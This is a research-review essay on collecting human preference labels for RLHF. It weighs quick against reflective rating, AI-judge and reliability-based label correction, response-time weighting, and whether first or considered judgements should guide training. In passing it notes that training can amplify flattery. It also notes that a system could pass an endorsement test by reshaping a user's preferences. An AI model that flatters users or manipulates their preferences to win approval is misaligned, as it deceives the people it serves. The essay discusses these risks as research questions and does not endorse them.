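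Removing bias is more valuable because it can change which answer training favours. Removing part of the bias is enough if the difference in quality outweighs what is left. In the rent example, that means reducing the bias from 2 points to less than 1.

The reflection step could itself introduce a new bias. Raters who must justify their choices may start to favour qualities that are easy to put into words, as the students who analysed their reasons for liking a jam seem to have done, while those who must look for errors may favour short answers because there is less to check. Each rater's labels might change only slightly, but if they all shift in the same direction, training can amplify the new bias just as it amplifies flattery.

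A direct test would collect first and considered judgements of the same pairs from separate groups of raters, train a reward model on each set, and then train a system with each reward model. Testing each reward model on more of the kind of labels it was trained on would be misleading. On pairs with a true gap of 1 point and no bias, even a perfect reward model would match only 73% of labels from raters at β = 1, but 88% from raters at β = 2. The reward model trained on considered labels would therefore appear better even if the only difference was that its test labels were less noisy. Both systems should answer the same new questions, including some with known correct answers and some that tend to elicit flattery or padded replies.

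## Is it better to slow raters down or to correct their labels afterwards?

Slowing raters down is worth the cost when quick raters tend to make the same mistakes, because collecting more quick labels can't correct a shared error. Correcting labels afterwards is cheaper, but it requires some sign of which labels are wrong, such as an AI judge's opinion, disagreement with other raters, low confidence or unusual speed. Each sign misses some kinds of error. None of the studies below directly compares the two approaches.

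### What a considered label has to beat

*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the question of whether giving raters more time helps or hurts when it means collecting fewer labels. The agenda is based on the assumption that every output has a level of quality that someone could in theory know, even if raters can't see it immediately.

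Suppose a quick label is right 65% of the time and a considered label takes three times as long. For the price of one considered label, a developer can buy three quick labels on the same pair and take the majority. If the raters err independently, all three are right 27.5% of the time (0.65³) and exactly two are right 44.4% of the time (3 × 0.65² × 0.35), so the majority is right 72% of the time. A considered label is then worth its cost only if it is right more often than that. If the three raters always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 65% of the time, which lowers the threshold for a considered label to 65%.

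Real raters probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose quick raters are right 88% of the time on seven pairs out of ten. On the other three, as in the rent example, a shared liking for headings means only 12% of labels are right. Average accuracy is still 65%, but the majority of three raters is right only 68% of the time. Even a hundred votes per pair couldn't raise that above 70%, because the majority would still be wrong on the misleading pairs.

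Developers often prefer to label three different pairs once each, as OpenAI mostly did in its summarisation project. As a rough rule, a label's value for training grows with the square of how far its accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. A quick label is right 65% of the time, which is 15 points better than guessing, so three quick labels are worth one label that is 26 points better (15² × 3 ≈ 26²). By this rule, a considered label must be right about 76% of the time to be worth three quick ones.

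| Use of three quick labels | Errors of quick raters | Accuracy a considered label must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on one pair | Fully shared | 65% |
| Majority vote on one pair | Shared on misleading pairs | 68% |
| Majority vote on one pair | Independent | 72% |
| One label on each of three pairs | Independent | About 76% |

McDonnell and colleagues' web-page labellers would pass all of these tests, since they reached 80% accuracy when they had to quote evidence, and experienced workers needed little extra time. Isler and Yilmaz's results with puzzles are less encouraging, because writing explanations took about four times as long and improved accuracy only slightly. Collecting four quick answers to each puzzle instead probably wouldn't have helped much either, because so many people gave the same tempting wrong answer.

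### Which choices deserve more time

A developer doesn't need to slow raters down on every judgement. UK AISI suggests that people should make both very easy and very hard choices quickly, citing *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (Masís, Chapman and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of two options. A higher threshold makes choices slower but more accurate, and the aim is to get as many correct answers per minute as possible.

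On an easy choice, the evidence soon settles the matter. On a hopeless one, such as a quiz question about a subject the person has never studied, more thought adds almost nothing, so it is better to guess and move on. Choices of middling difficulty deserve the most time. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* gives a formula for the best balance:

t / T = 1 / [ 1/(e × ln((1 − e)/e)) + 1/(1 − 2e) ]

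Here t is the thinking time, T is the fixed time each choice takes apart from thinking, and e is the error rate at the best pace. If reading two answers and clicking takes a rater 60 seconds, the formula gives these thinking times.

| Accuracy at the best pace | Best thinking time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 11 seconds |
| 60% | 5 seconds |
| 51% | Under 1 second |

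The pattern matters more than the exact seconds, because the model describes simple perceptual choices. The formula also counts every correct answer equally, including lucky guesses. That suits an animal working for water, but a guess about a pair that is too hard to judge gives a reward model no useful information. Raters should be able to skip such pairs quickly instead of guessing.

Raters also don't know how hard a pair is until they start judging it. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* shows that, when easy and hard choices are mixed, the best threshold for deciding may rise, fall or stay constant over time, depending on the mixture. Making raters wait the same amount of time on every pair doesn't allow for this adjustment.

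In their own experiments, Masís and colleagues also found that responding slowly can help learning. They trained 26 rats to tell two objects apart, with water for a correct choice and a timeout for a wrong one. At first the rats responded too slowly to earn the most water per minute, and one representative rat missed out on more than 20% of what it could have earned. The researchers then randomly assigned 12 trained rats to respond either more slowly or more quickly than usual to new objects. The slow group learned faster and was earning more water per minute by halfway through the experiment. Other rats, given objects that were invisible or nearly so, slowed down briefly and then sped up, apparently because there was nothing to learn.

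The rats found out after every choice whether they were right, but raters seldom get that feedback outside training. The argument that working slowly at first improves later performance therefore applies best to practice comparisons with feedback. It doesn't show that raters should stay slow once they know the task.

### Using an AI judge to discount biased labels

Instead of slowing raters, a developer can have an AI judge look for labels that bias has probably influenced. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving each label its own β, the number in the Bradley-Terry model that says how closely labels follow quality:

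β = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is the judge's estimate of the probability that the label reflects a bias, θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With the settings for the larger dataset (k = 30 and θ = 0.4), a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of almost 1, while one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002 and has almost no effect on the reward model.

The larger dataset contains about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues kept only the least and most biased answers to each question and treated the least biased as correct. They simulated raters by giving each training question one label for the correct answer and, in the main test, three for the biased one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often the trained system chose the correct answer.

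| Correct and biased labels per question | β fixed at 1 | β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 and 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 and 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model without this training chose correctly 42.4% of the time. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the method raised accuracy from about 10% to 49.2%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

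The gap between the columns is large partly because the baseline could not have succeeded. Any fixed β scales correct and biased labels equally, so the three biased labels always outweigh the correct one. When β varies, the correct label outweighs them if its β is more than three times that of each biased label. Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β for every label on a question likely to provoke bias, whichever answer the rater chose. This did no better than a fixed β because it also scales the correct and biased labels on a question equally.

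A fairer baseline would have used the judge's own choices as labels. On the larger dataset, the judge identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time, while only 25% of the simulated labels in the main test were correct. A developer with such a judge might do better by ignoring these raters. To improve the judge's accuracy, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types it usually got wrong, then reversed its verdicts on those types.

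The method can remove shared biases that the judge can detect. The trained system's accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for all 21 bias types on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time. But it was at most 1 point higher for the four types on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

An AI judge that shares the raters' bias would be worse than one that guesses at random. The AI judges in Dekoninck and colleagues' study favoured long answers at least as much as people did. A judge with that bias could lower β for a rater who rightly picked the short answer about rent and leave the other labels at full strength. Horter and colleagues tested how well their weights hold up when the judge makes random errors, but not when it shares the raters' bias. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks being paternalistic,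 and they defend the method only for biases that psychologists have long studied.

Every question in this experiment had at least one correct label, so discounting the others still left something to learn from. In real preference data, a pair may have only one label. If that label is biased, discounting it leaves the reward model with nothing to learn from that pair.

Researchers could instead use the judge's score to choose which pairs raters label slowly. In the earlier mix of ten pairs, suppose a judge could identify the three misleading ones, and raters who took three times as long got those right 80% of the time. Labeling all ten pairs would take as much time as 16 quick labels, compared with 30 for three quick votes on each. About 86% of the verdicts would be right instead of 68%. These figures are invented and assume a perfect judge, but they suggest that slowing raters and using an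 AI judge can work better together than separately.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

Careless raters leave a different trace, because they often disagree with everyone else. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use this to estimate which raters to trust, adapting a statistical method from 1979. It works as follows:

1. The software starts with a provisional verdict on each pair: A is better, B is better, or they tie.
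2. For each rater, it estimates how often they give each label when the provisional verdict is A, B or a tie. A rater's reliability score is the average rate at which they match the verdict.
3. It recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle.
4. It drops the pairs it considers ties, and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable raters agree.

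Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two others who are each right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand and there are no ties, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)² = 4. The method labels A as better with 80% confidence, although B won the vote.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs labeled by 227 raters. They trained language models with DPO and measured how often automatic graders chose the trained model's answers over those of older GPT-4 models. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

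| Treatment of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident labels removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Both | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The gains are modest and don't appear on every test. With another model, Qwen2.5, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the benefit for Llama came from the reliability estimates, which also raised the share of pairs dropped as ties from 12% to 29%. The experiments didn't include a simpler rule that drops the same number of disputed pairs, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on knowing which raters to trust.

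The method can reduce noise from careless raters and correct for personal habits, such as choosing a tie whenever the decision is difficult. It needs several labels on many pairs and many labels from each rater. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the lowest scores in MultiPref to raters who had labelled too few pairs. Their second dataset did not identify raters, so they treated all labels in the same list position as if they came from one person.

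Reliability here means agreement with the other raters, so the method can't remove a bias they share and may strengthen it. If four raters prefer B for its headings and a fifth disagrees after checking the sum, the fifth would look unreliable, as would someone with unusual values. Huang and colleagues say that their hidden "true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be objectively correct, but training still treats departures from it as errors.

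### Weighting by confidence and response time

UK AISI also suggests giving more weight to labels that raters are sure about. This could reduce noise if raters know when they are guessing. It can't correct confident errors, and a rater misled by B's friendly explanation may be very sure that 33 years is right. In Huang and colleagues' test, removing the least confident labels helped on two measures and hurt on the third.

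*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that uses only the order of these signals. The method ranks the comparisons in a small group from strongest to weakest preference, then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in score. For response time and stated strength, it compares labels only with others from the same rater, so a fast reader doesn't appear to have stronger opinions than a slow one.

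They also used MultiPref, where raters had marked each preference as "clear" or "slight". They repeated each test 30 times and measured the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate set of test questions. Ranking by stated strength raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over an ordinary reward model, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Ranking by response time didn't help. Ranking by agreement among the four raters of each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points, but a developer who buys only one label per pair can't use this method.

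Response time may have failed because of the form raters filled in. MultiPref's raters also had to judge several qualities and write justifications, so the recorded time included much more than making the choice. Reflection steps cause the same problem, since an enforced wait or a written reason hides how quickly the rater would have decided. A developer may therefore have to choose between slowing raters down and learning from their response times.

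In theory, response times can reveal how strongly raters prefer one answer, which choices alone can't. Suppose 60% of raters think A is 1 point better and 40% think B is 2 points better. The average opinion favours B by 0.2 points, yet at β = 2 about 54% of labels favour A, because each rater casts only one vote however strongly they feel. In the drift-diffusion model, people with stronger preferences decide faster, so the raters who think B is better would take about two-thirds as long on average as those who think A is better.

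In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that converts each choice and its response time into an estimate of how strongly the rater felt, then averages the estimates. They prove that, if the underlying model of choices and response times is right, the result approaches the true average preference as labels accumulate, even when each anonymous rater gives only one. The method corrects the distortion that comes from counting strong and weak preferences equally. It can't remove a bias such as a preference for headings, because raters who strongly prefer headings will choose them quickly, and the algorithm will count those choices as strong preferences.

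The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before choosing, so a careless rater who clicks at once would seem to have a very strong preference. This is a real risk, because the least steady group in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study answered faster than one of the steadier groups. A developer who discards very quick labels would be assuming the opposite, that speed is a sign of carelessness.

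Echenique and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated choices and on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between less money now and more money later. They measured how closely the estimated preferences matched the average of models fitted to each person separately, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding response times raised the match from about 0.994 to 0.998, so choices alone did nearly as well. Neither test involved AI answers, which take much longer to read than two sums of money.

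The basic drift-diffusion model also doesn't fit people perfectly. It predicts that correct and incorrect answers of the same difficulty take equally long. In *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019) had people judge the direction of moving dots and found that slower answers were less accurate. A slow label may therefore be a sign of hesitation rather than care. The study is only weak evidence about deliberately slowing raters down, because participants chose their own pace.

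### An experiment to settle the choice

A decisive experiment would randomly assign raters to three groups and pay each group for the same number of hours. The first group would label quickly. The second would reflect on every pair before choosing, for example by checking the main claim. The third would reflect only on pairs that an AI judge had flagged and label the rest quickly. In 1,000 hours, the first group would produce 60,000 labels at one minute each, and the second would produce 20,000 at three minutes each. If every group labeled the same number of pairs instead, the comparison would leave out the extra time that reflection takes.

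The researchers could then apply each correction method to the quick labels and to the considered ones. They would need several labels for some pairs to estimate reliability. All raters would state their confidence after choosing, and the software would record reading time separately from deciding time where possible. The cost of running the AI judge should count towards the budget.

Some pairs should have a known correct answer. The longer, better-presented answer should be wrong in half of these pairs and right in the other half, so that the experiment can detect raters or judges who overcorrect. Reliably distinguishing 72% accuracy from 76% would take about 1,900 of these labels per group, and more in practice because labels from the same rater are correlated. Other pairs should involve taste or values, such as two letters of condolence. Nobody can score labels on these pairs as right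 or wrong, but they can show whether reflection makes labels more consistent or moves them in a shared direction.

Each rater should also judge 15 to 20 pairs again a few days later, under the same conditions. If a method improves self-consistency but not accuracy on pairs with known answers, it has reduced noise but not bias.

Finally, the researchers should train a reward model and a system on each set of labels, starting from the same language model and repeating each run several times. They should compare the systems after training has moved them equally far from their original behaviour, because less noisy labels would otherwise change a system more. The test should include new questions with known answers, and experts with plenty of time should judge the responses to the other questions without knowing which system wrote them. The AI judge used to set β should be excluded, since it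 would favour systems trained to match its judgments.

If corrected quick labels produce as good a system as labels made after reflection, the developer can let raters work quickly and pay for the correction. If labels made after reflection do better mainly on the kinds of pairs that the AI judge gets wrong, the developer should slow raters down on those pairs and correct quick labels on the rest.

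## Which judgement should a system be trained on, the first or the considered one?

Using experts with plenty of time as the final judges of a trained system assumes that considered judgements are the right standard. They usually are for questions of fact, provided that raters can find the facts. The assumption is harder to defend for questions of value and taste, because asking raters to reflect may create a preference rather than reveal one they already had.

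Suppose a frightened user writes that a mole on her arm has changed shape. A comforting answer tells her that moles change all the time and she can stop worrying. A careful answer says that most such moles are harmless, but a doctor should look at hers soon. Many raters might prefer the comforting answer at first, although a change in shape is a warning sign of skin cancer.

### The case for considered judgements

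Irving and Askell argue for considered judgement in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay that calls for experiments on how people judge AI systems. They define human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They expect people's direct answers to reflect mostly Type 1 thinking, but think developers should want a combination of Type 1 and Type 2. People may also lack specialist knowledge, or face a question that nobody could work out in their head.

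Irving and Askell therefore imagine removing these limits. The person has all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helps to avoid them. A developer could define the right answer as the one this person would give. The essay calls this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers usually use for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

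Training on the considered judgement is attractive because it can serve preferences people already have. A rater who picks the comforting answer presumably wants the user to be safe and believes the user is safe. Once the rater learns about the warning sign, the same wish leads them to pick the careful answer.

No real rater has unlimited time, so a reflection step can only go part of the way towards reflective equilibrium, the ideal stopping point where no further argument would change the answer. The essay suggests asking which answer people prefer in light of a particular argument. It also describes debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, they discuss whether the judge should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. One debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited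 one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would choose Alaska, while one who heard the reply would choose Bali. Both judgements are considered, but they differ because the thinking stopped at different points.

A person's views may never settle, even after long reflection. Irving and Askell doubt that this settled state, called reflective equilibrium, is well defined for real people, and they expect it to interact with people's biases in complex ways. If hearing the same arguments in a different order left someone with a different view, there would be no single answer to train towards. More argument could also strengthen a bias, because a judge who likes hearing a prejudice confirmed will reward the debater who confirms it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, though they call this an intuition.

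They also expect people to go on disagreeing at reflective equilibrium. An AI system should then choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the question to further human deliberation.

### Is there a preference to uncover?

The main objection is that reflection may have nothing to uncover. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often form a preference in the course of answering a question about it. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, people chose between two bets and also named the lowest price at which they would sell each one:

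- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little, whereas they focus more on the chance of winning when they choose.

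Economists tried to remove the effect with stronger incentives and better controls, and mostly failed. The effect did disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which shows that people can learn to be consistent, but not that they had a consistent preference all along.

A rater could similarly pick the careful answer from a pair but score the comforting one higher when rating each separately. If the preference didn't exist before the question, neither method has measured it correctly. Slovic applies this view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as many comparisons of AI answers are.

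*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) takes the objection further, criticising economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, even if owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to double its value. Infante and colleagues argue that to call one figure the true preference, economists have to imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside the person.

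*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that corrected preferences don't require an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. The purpose of reflection would then be to find and resolve contradictions. But the need for consistency would not always show how to resolve them, since valuing the mug at $3 both times is as consistent as valuing it at $7 both times.

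Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, a household makes a mistake when confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it needs to for identical electricity, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. The medical claim about the mole is similar, because evidence can show that it is wrong. Whether an answer should sound warm or brisk is more like the value of the mug, which evidence can't settle in the same way.

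### Who chooses what raters consider?

If a reflection step helps to form a preference, whoever writes the deliberation prompt influences that preference. "Would this answer keep the user safe?" and "How would this answer make a frightened person feel?" are both reasonable questions, but they lead raters to prefer different answers. A developer who asks every rater the same one shifts all the labels in the same direction.

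Slovic describes a similar worry about doctors, raised by the philosopher MacLean. A doctor who explains the options to a patient also helps form the patient's preference, and should do so knowingly and without dominating. A language model had this role in Blair and colleagues' dialogue system, and different suggestions might have led participants to a different idea of respect. The influence can also be unintentional. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded a question, they moved raters towards a rule they hadn't intended.

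One reply is that first judgements aren't free of influence either. The form of the question changed the preferences of the people in the casino, even though they had no deliberation prompt. Infante and colleagues discuss the well-known example of cafeteria customers, who tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. A rating page also has to be laid out somehow, so removing the reflection step leaves other influences in place. But it does remove one that may be unusually strong, because a prompt can direct raters' attention to specific considerations.

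A developer could use a more neutral prompt, such as "What matters most in this case?" This lets raters choose what to consider, but it may have less effect, like the general instructions in the experiments on puzzles and the death penalty. For factual questions, there is little reason to use a less effective prompt, because a prompt to check a medical claim directs raters to evidence that anyone can examine. For questions of value, a less effective prompt may be worth using if it steers raters less.

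Developers could also assign raters different prompts at random and compare the results. Suppose 80% of raters choose a frank answer after a prompt about honesty, but only 45% do after a prompt about the user's feelings. Much of the preference then depends on the prompt, and the developer shouldn't treat either figure as what people really want. If the figures were 72% and 68%, the preference would at least be stable across those two prompts. Somebody still has to choose the prompts, so this method measures how much they steer raters but doesn't stop them from doing so. Publishing the prompts would let others object to the choice or try their own.

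### What people say they value and what they reward

People's general priorities don't depend on any one answer, so they might seem a good check on quick judgements. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared people's priorities with their quick judgements in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations that Ghafouri and colleagues also used. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Participants first rated how much it mattered to them that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

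The researchers tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. The result depended on how the researchers measured the quality. The last column shows the average change in reward, in rating points, when a person's relative priority for the quality rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure of a quality | What it captures | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | For "factual", numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
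| Weighted mix of 12 text features | Features that predict how participants perceive the quality | 0.33 |
| Reputation of the model that wrote the answer | Other participants' average opinion of it on that quality | 0.85 |

People's priorities did match their scores when the measure was based on other people's impressions. General quality could explain part of this match, because a model with a good reputation for one thing tended to have a good reputation for everything. After the researchers removed the effect of general quality, a link of 0.29 remained.

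Length mattered much more than any of these differences, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher, with the other measured features and the model held constant. Participants also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual, so rewarding length may feel consistent to someone who says they value facts. Reminding such a rater only that facts matter could lead them to choose the longer answer again. The study can't show whether participants rewarded accuracy, because none of its measures tested whether the answers were true.

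Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. How they ranked their general priorities didn't predict this, so raters' views on a particular feature may be more useful than a ranking of broad ideals.

Even specific requests helped little in predicting individual choices. A model of what participants liked in general correctly predicted which of two answers a person scored higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's stated priorities didn't detectably improve accuracy, and adding their written feedback from other conversations improved it by 0.13 percentage points. A better general model, with no personal information, improved it by 1.11 points. With so few conversations per person, Chen and colleagues could detect stable differences in taste across the group but couldn't estimate any one person's taste reliably.

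The study shows why a developer can't derive the right label just from what a rater says they value. Two people who both put safety first may still disagree about how to answer the frightened user safely. The study doesn't test a reflection step, because a general priority isn't a considered judgement of a particular answer.

### Would people still endorse the judgement later?

Another way to choose between a first and a considered judgement is to ask people later which they stand by. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a formal version of this test for AI systems that people use over a long period. A system passes if

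D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D is how dissatisfied the person is when looking back. D is high if the person would have preferred some readily available alternative, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the developer will tolerate.

A system could pass by changing the person. If it convinced the frightened user that doctors only cause trouble, she might later approve of the comforting answer. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit the system's influence as well. They cap how far the person's expected preferences can differ from those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system, both at each step and in total over time. They also forbid the system from adding to the factual errors that shape a person's preferences, but this rule doesn't cover moral disagreement.

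When raters are asked to reflect, it is important to separate changes in their factual beliefs from changes in their values. Suppose 70% of raters choose the comforting answer at first, but only 20% do after reading about warning signs. Under a cap on label changes, this 50-point shift would count as dangerous influence, even if every rater cared about the user's safety throughout and only their beliefs had changed.

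The formulas don't determine how long to wait before asking, what baseline to use or how much influence is too much. Kanwal and Tran call these open questions that involve value judgements. They also note that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences come from something harmful, such as addiction.

Reflecting before a choice doesn't always make people more likely to endorse it later. In the poster experiment in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students who hadn't analysed why they liked or disliked the posters were more satisfied with their choice afterwards. According to The Dish's *How Do We Know What We Want?* (2013), a blog summary, 95% of those students took home an art print instead of a humorous poster, compared with 64% of those who had explained their likes and dislikes. Mind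 Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports that the comparison group had explained why they chose their degree subject, so the act of giving reasons can't account for the difference by itself.

People sometimes change their minds because they learn what happened. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters simulated consequences before they give feedback, and argues from a mathematical model that this generally reduces misalignment. Feedback given straight after an answer depends on what the person expects to happen, and a system can make the person more optimistic without improving the outcome, as the comforting answer about the mole does.

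Hindsight about a single outcome could still mislead raters. Suppose 95 out of 100 such moles are harmless. A rater who saw one simulated outcome at random would usually see a user who skipped the doctor and was fine. If an unnecessary appointment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 100, the comforting answer causes 5 units of harm on average and the careful one at most about 1. Raters would need to see the range of outcomes to compare the two answers. *RLHS* averages over possible outcomes, but it relies on the AI's own model of the world to predict them, so errors in that model would mislead the raters too.

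### More than one acceptable answer

Whichever judgement a developer prefers, a comparison produces a single winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can hide other good answers. For example, the question of when Malaysia became independent can be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who considers both dates acceptable can't record that by picking one.

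The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each question, three people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 questions (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For example, on a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted an answer giving practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the user's career.

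The 79% figure can't show that participants shared a reasoned view of the additional answers. They marked 65% of all the answers as acceptable, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Their written justifications are better evidence, but the paper gives only a few examples. "Acceptable" is also a weak standard, since a person can accept two answers while clearly preferring one.

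The point about forced choice doesn't depend on the 79%. As Chua and colleagues observe, a form that requires a winner always produces one, so it can create the appearance of a shared preference. With a 60–40 split, a reward model scores the losing answer only 0.4 below the winner. If a deliberation prompt moved the split to 80–20, the gap would grow to 1.4, and training would make the less popular answer much rarer even if every rater still found it acceptable. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable before asking which is better would preserve that information.

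### Which judgement to use for the health advice

The two answers about the mole differ in accuracy and in tone, so a single label can't show which difference decided the rater's choice. A developer could separate the issues by asking first whether the user needs to see a doctor. If she does, raters could then compare two accurate answers, one that mentions cancer and one that only says a doctor should check the mole. That is a question of value, because it involves weighing openness against sparing her distress. Finally, raters could compare two answers with the same content, one that opens with sympathy and one that opens with the advice, which is largely a matter of taste.

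The table applies each position to these questions.

| Position | Does she need a doctor? | Should the answer mention cancer? | Sympathy or advice first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train towards reflective equilibrium | Considered judgement, with medical sources | Considered judgement; if people still disagree, an answer that both sides find reasonable | Considered judgement, which may keep the first reaction |
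| Treat preferences as constructed | Considered judgement, because there is evidence to check | Neither has special authority; compare several prompts | Either could be valid; first reaction if that is what the developer wants to measure |
| Rely on later endorsement | The judgement that holds up once raters know the range of outcomes | The judgement people still endorse later | The same test, which may favour the first reaction |
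| Preserve all acceptable answers | Considered judgement, to exclude false answers | Every accurate answer that raters accept | Every accurate answer that raters accept |

The positions agree on the factual question, though they define preference differently. An answer's popularity with raters can't replace the check, because most raters may not know the warning sign.

A developer has good reason to collect considered judgements on whether to mention cancer, since raters may not at first think about what the user would want to know. Those judgements are less trustworthy if they change with the prompt. If raters remain divided, the system could tell the user to see a doctor and offer to explain why, so she can decide how much to hear.

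For the opening sentence, there is a stronger case for training on the first reaction. The user will probably read the answer once, quickly and while frightened, whereas a rater who analyses the wording for five minutes judges it under very different conditions. Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment also suggests that analysis can distort this kind of judgement. A calm rater's first reaction is still only a guess at the user's, so feedback from people who have had a similar scare would be more relevant. Such feedback is safe to use here only because both versions tell her to see a doctor.
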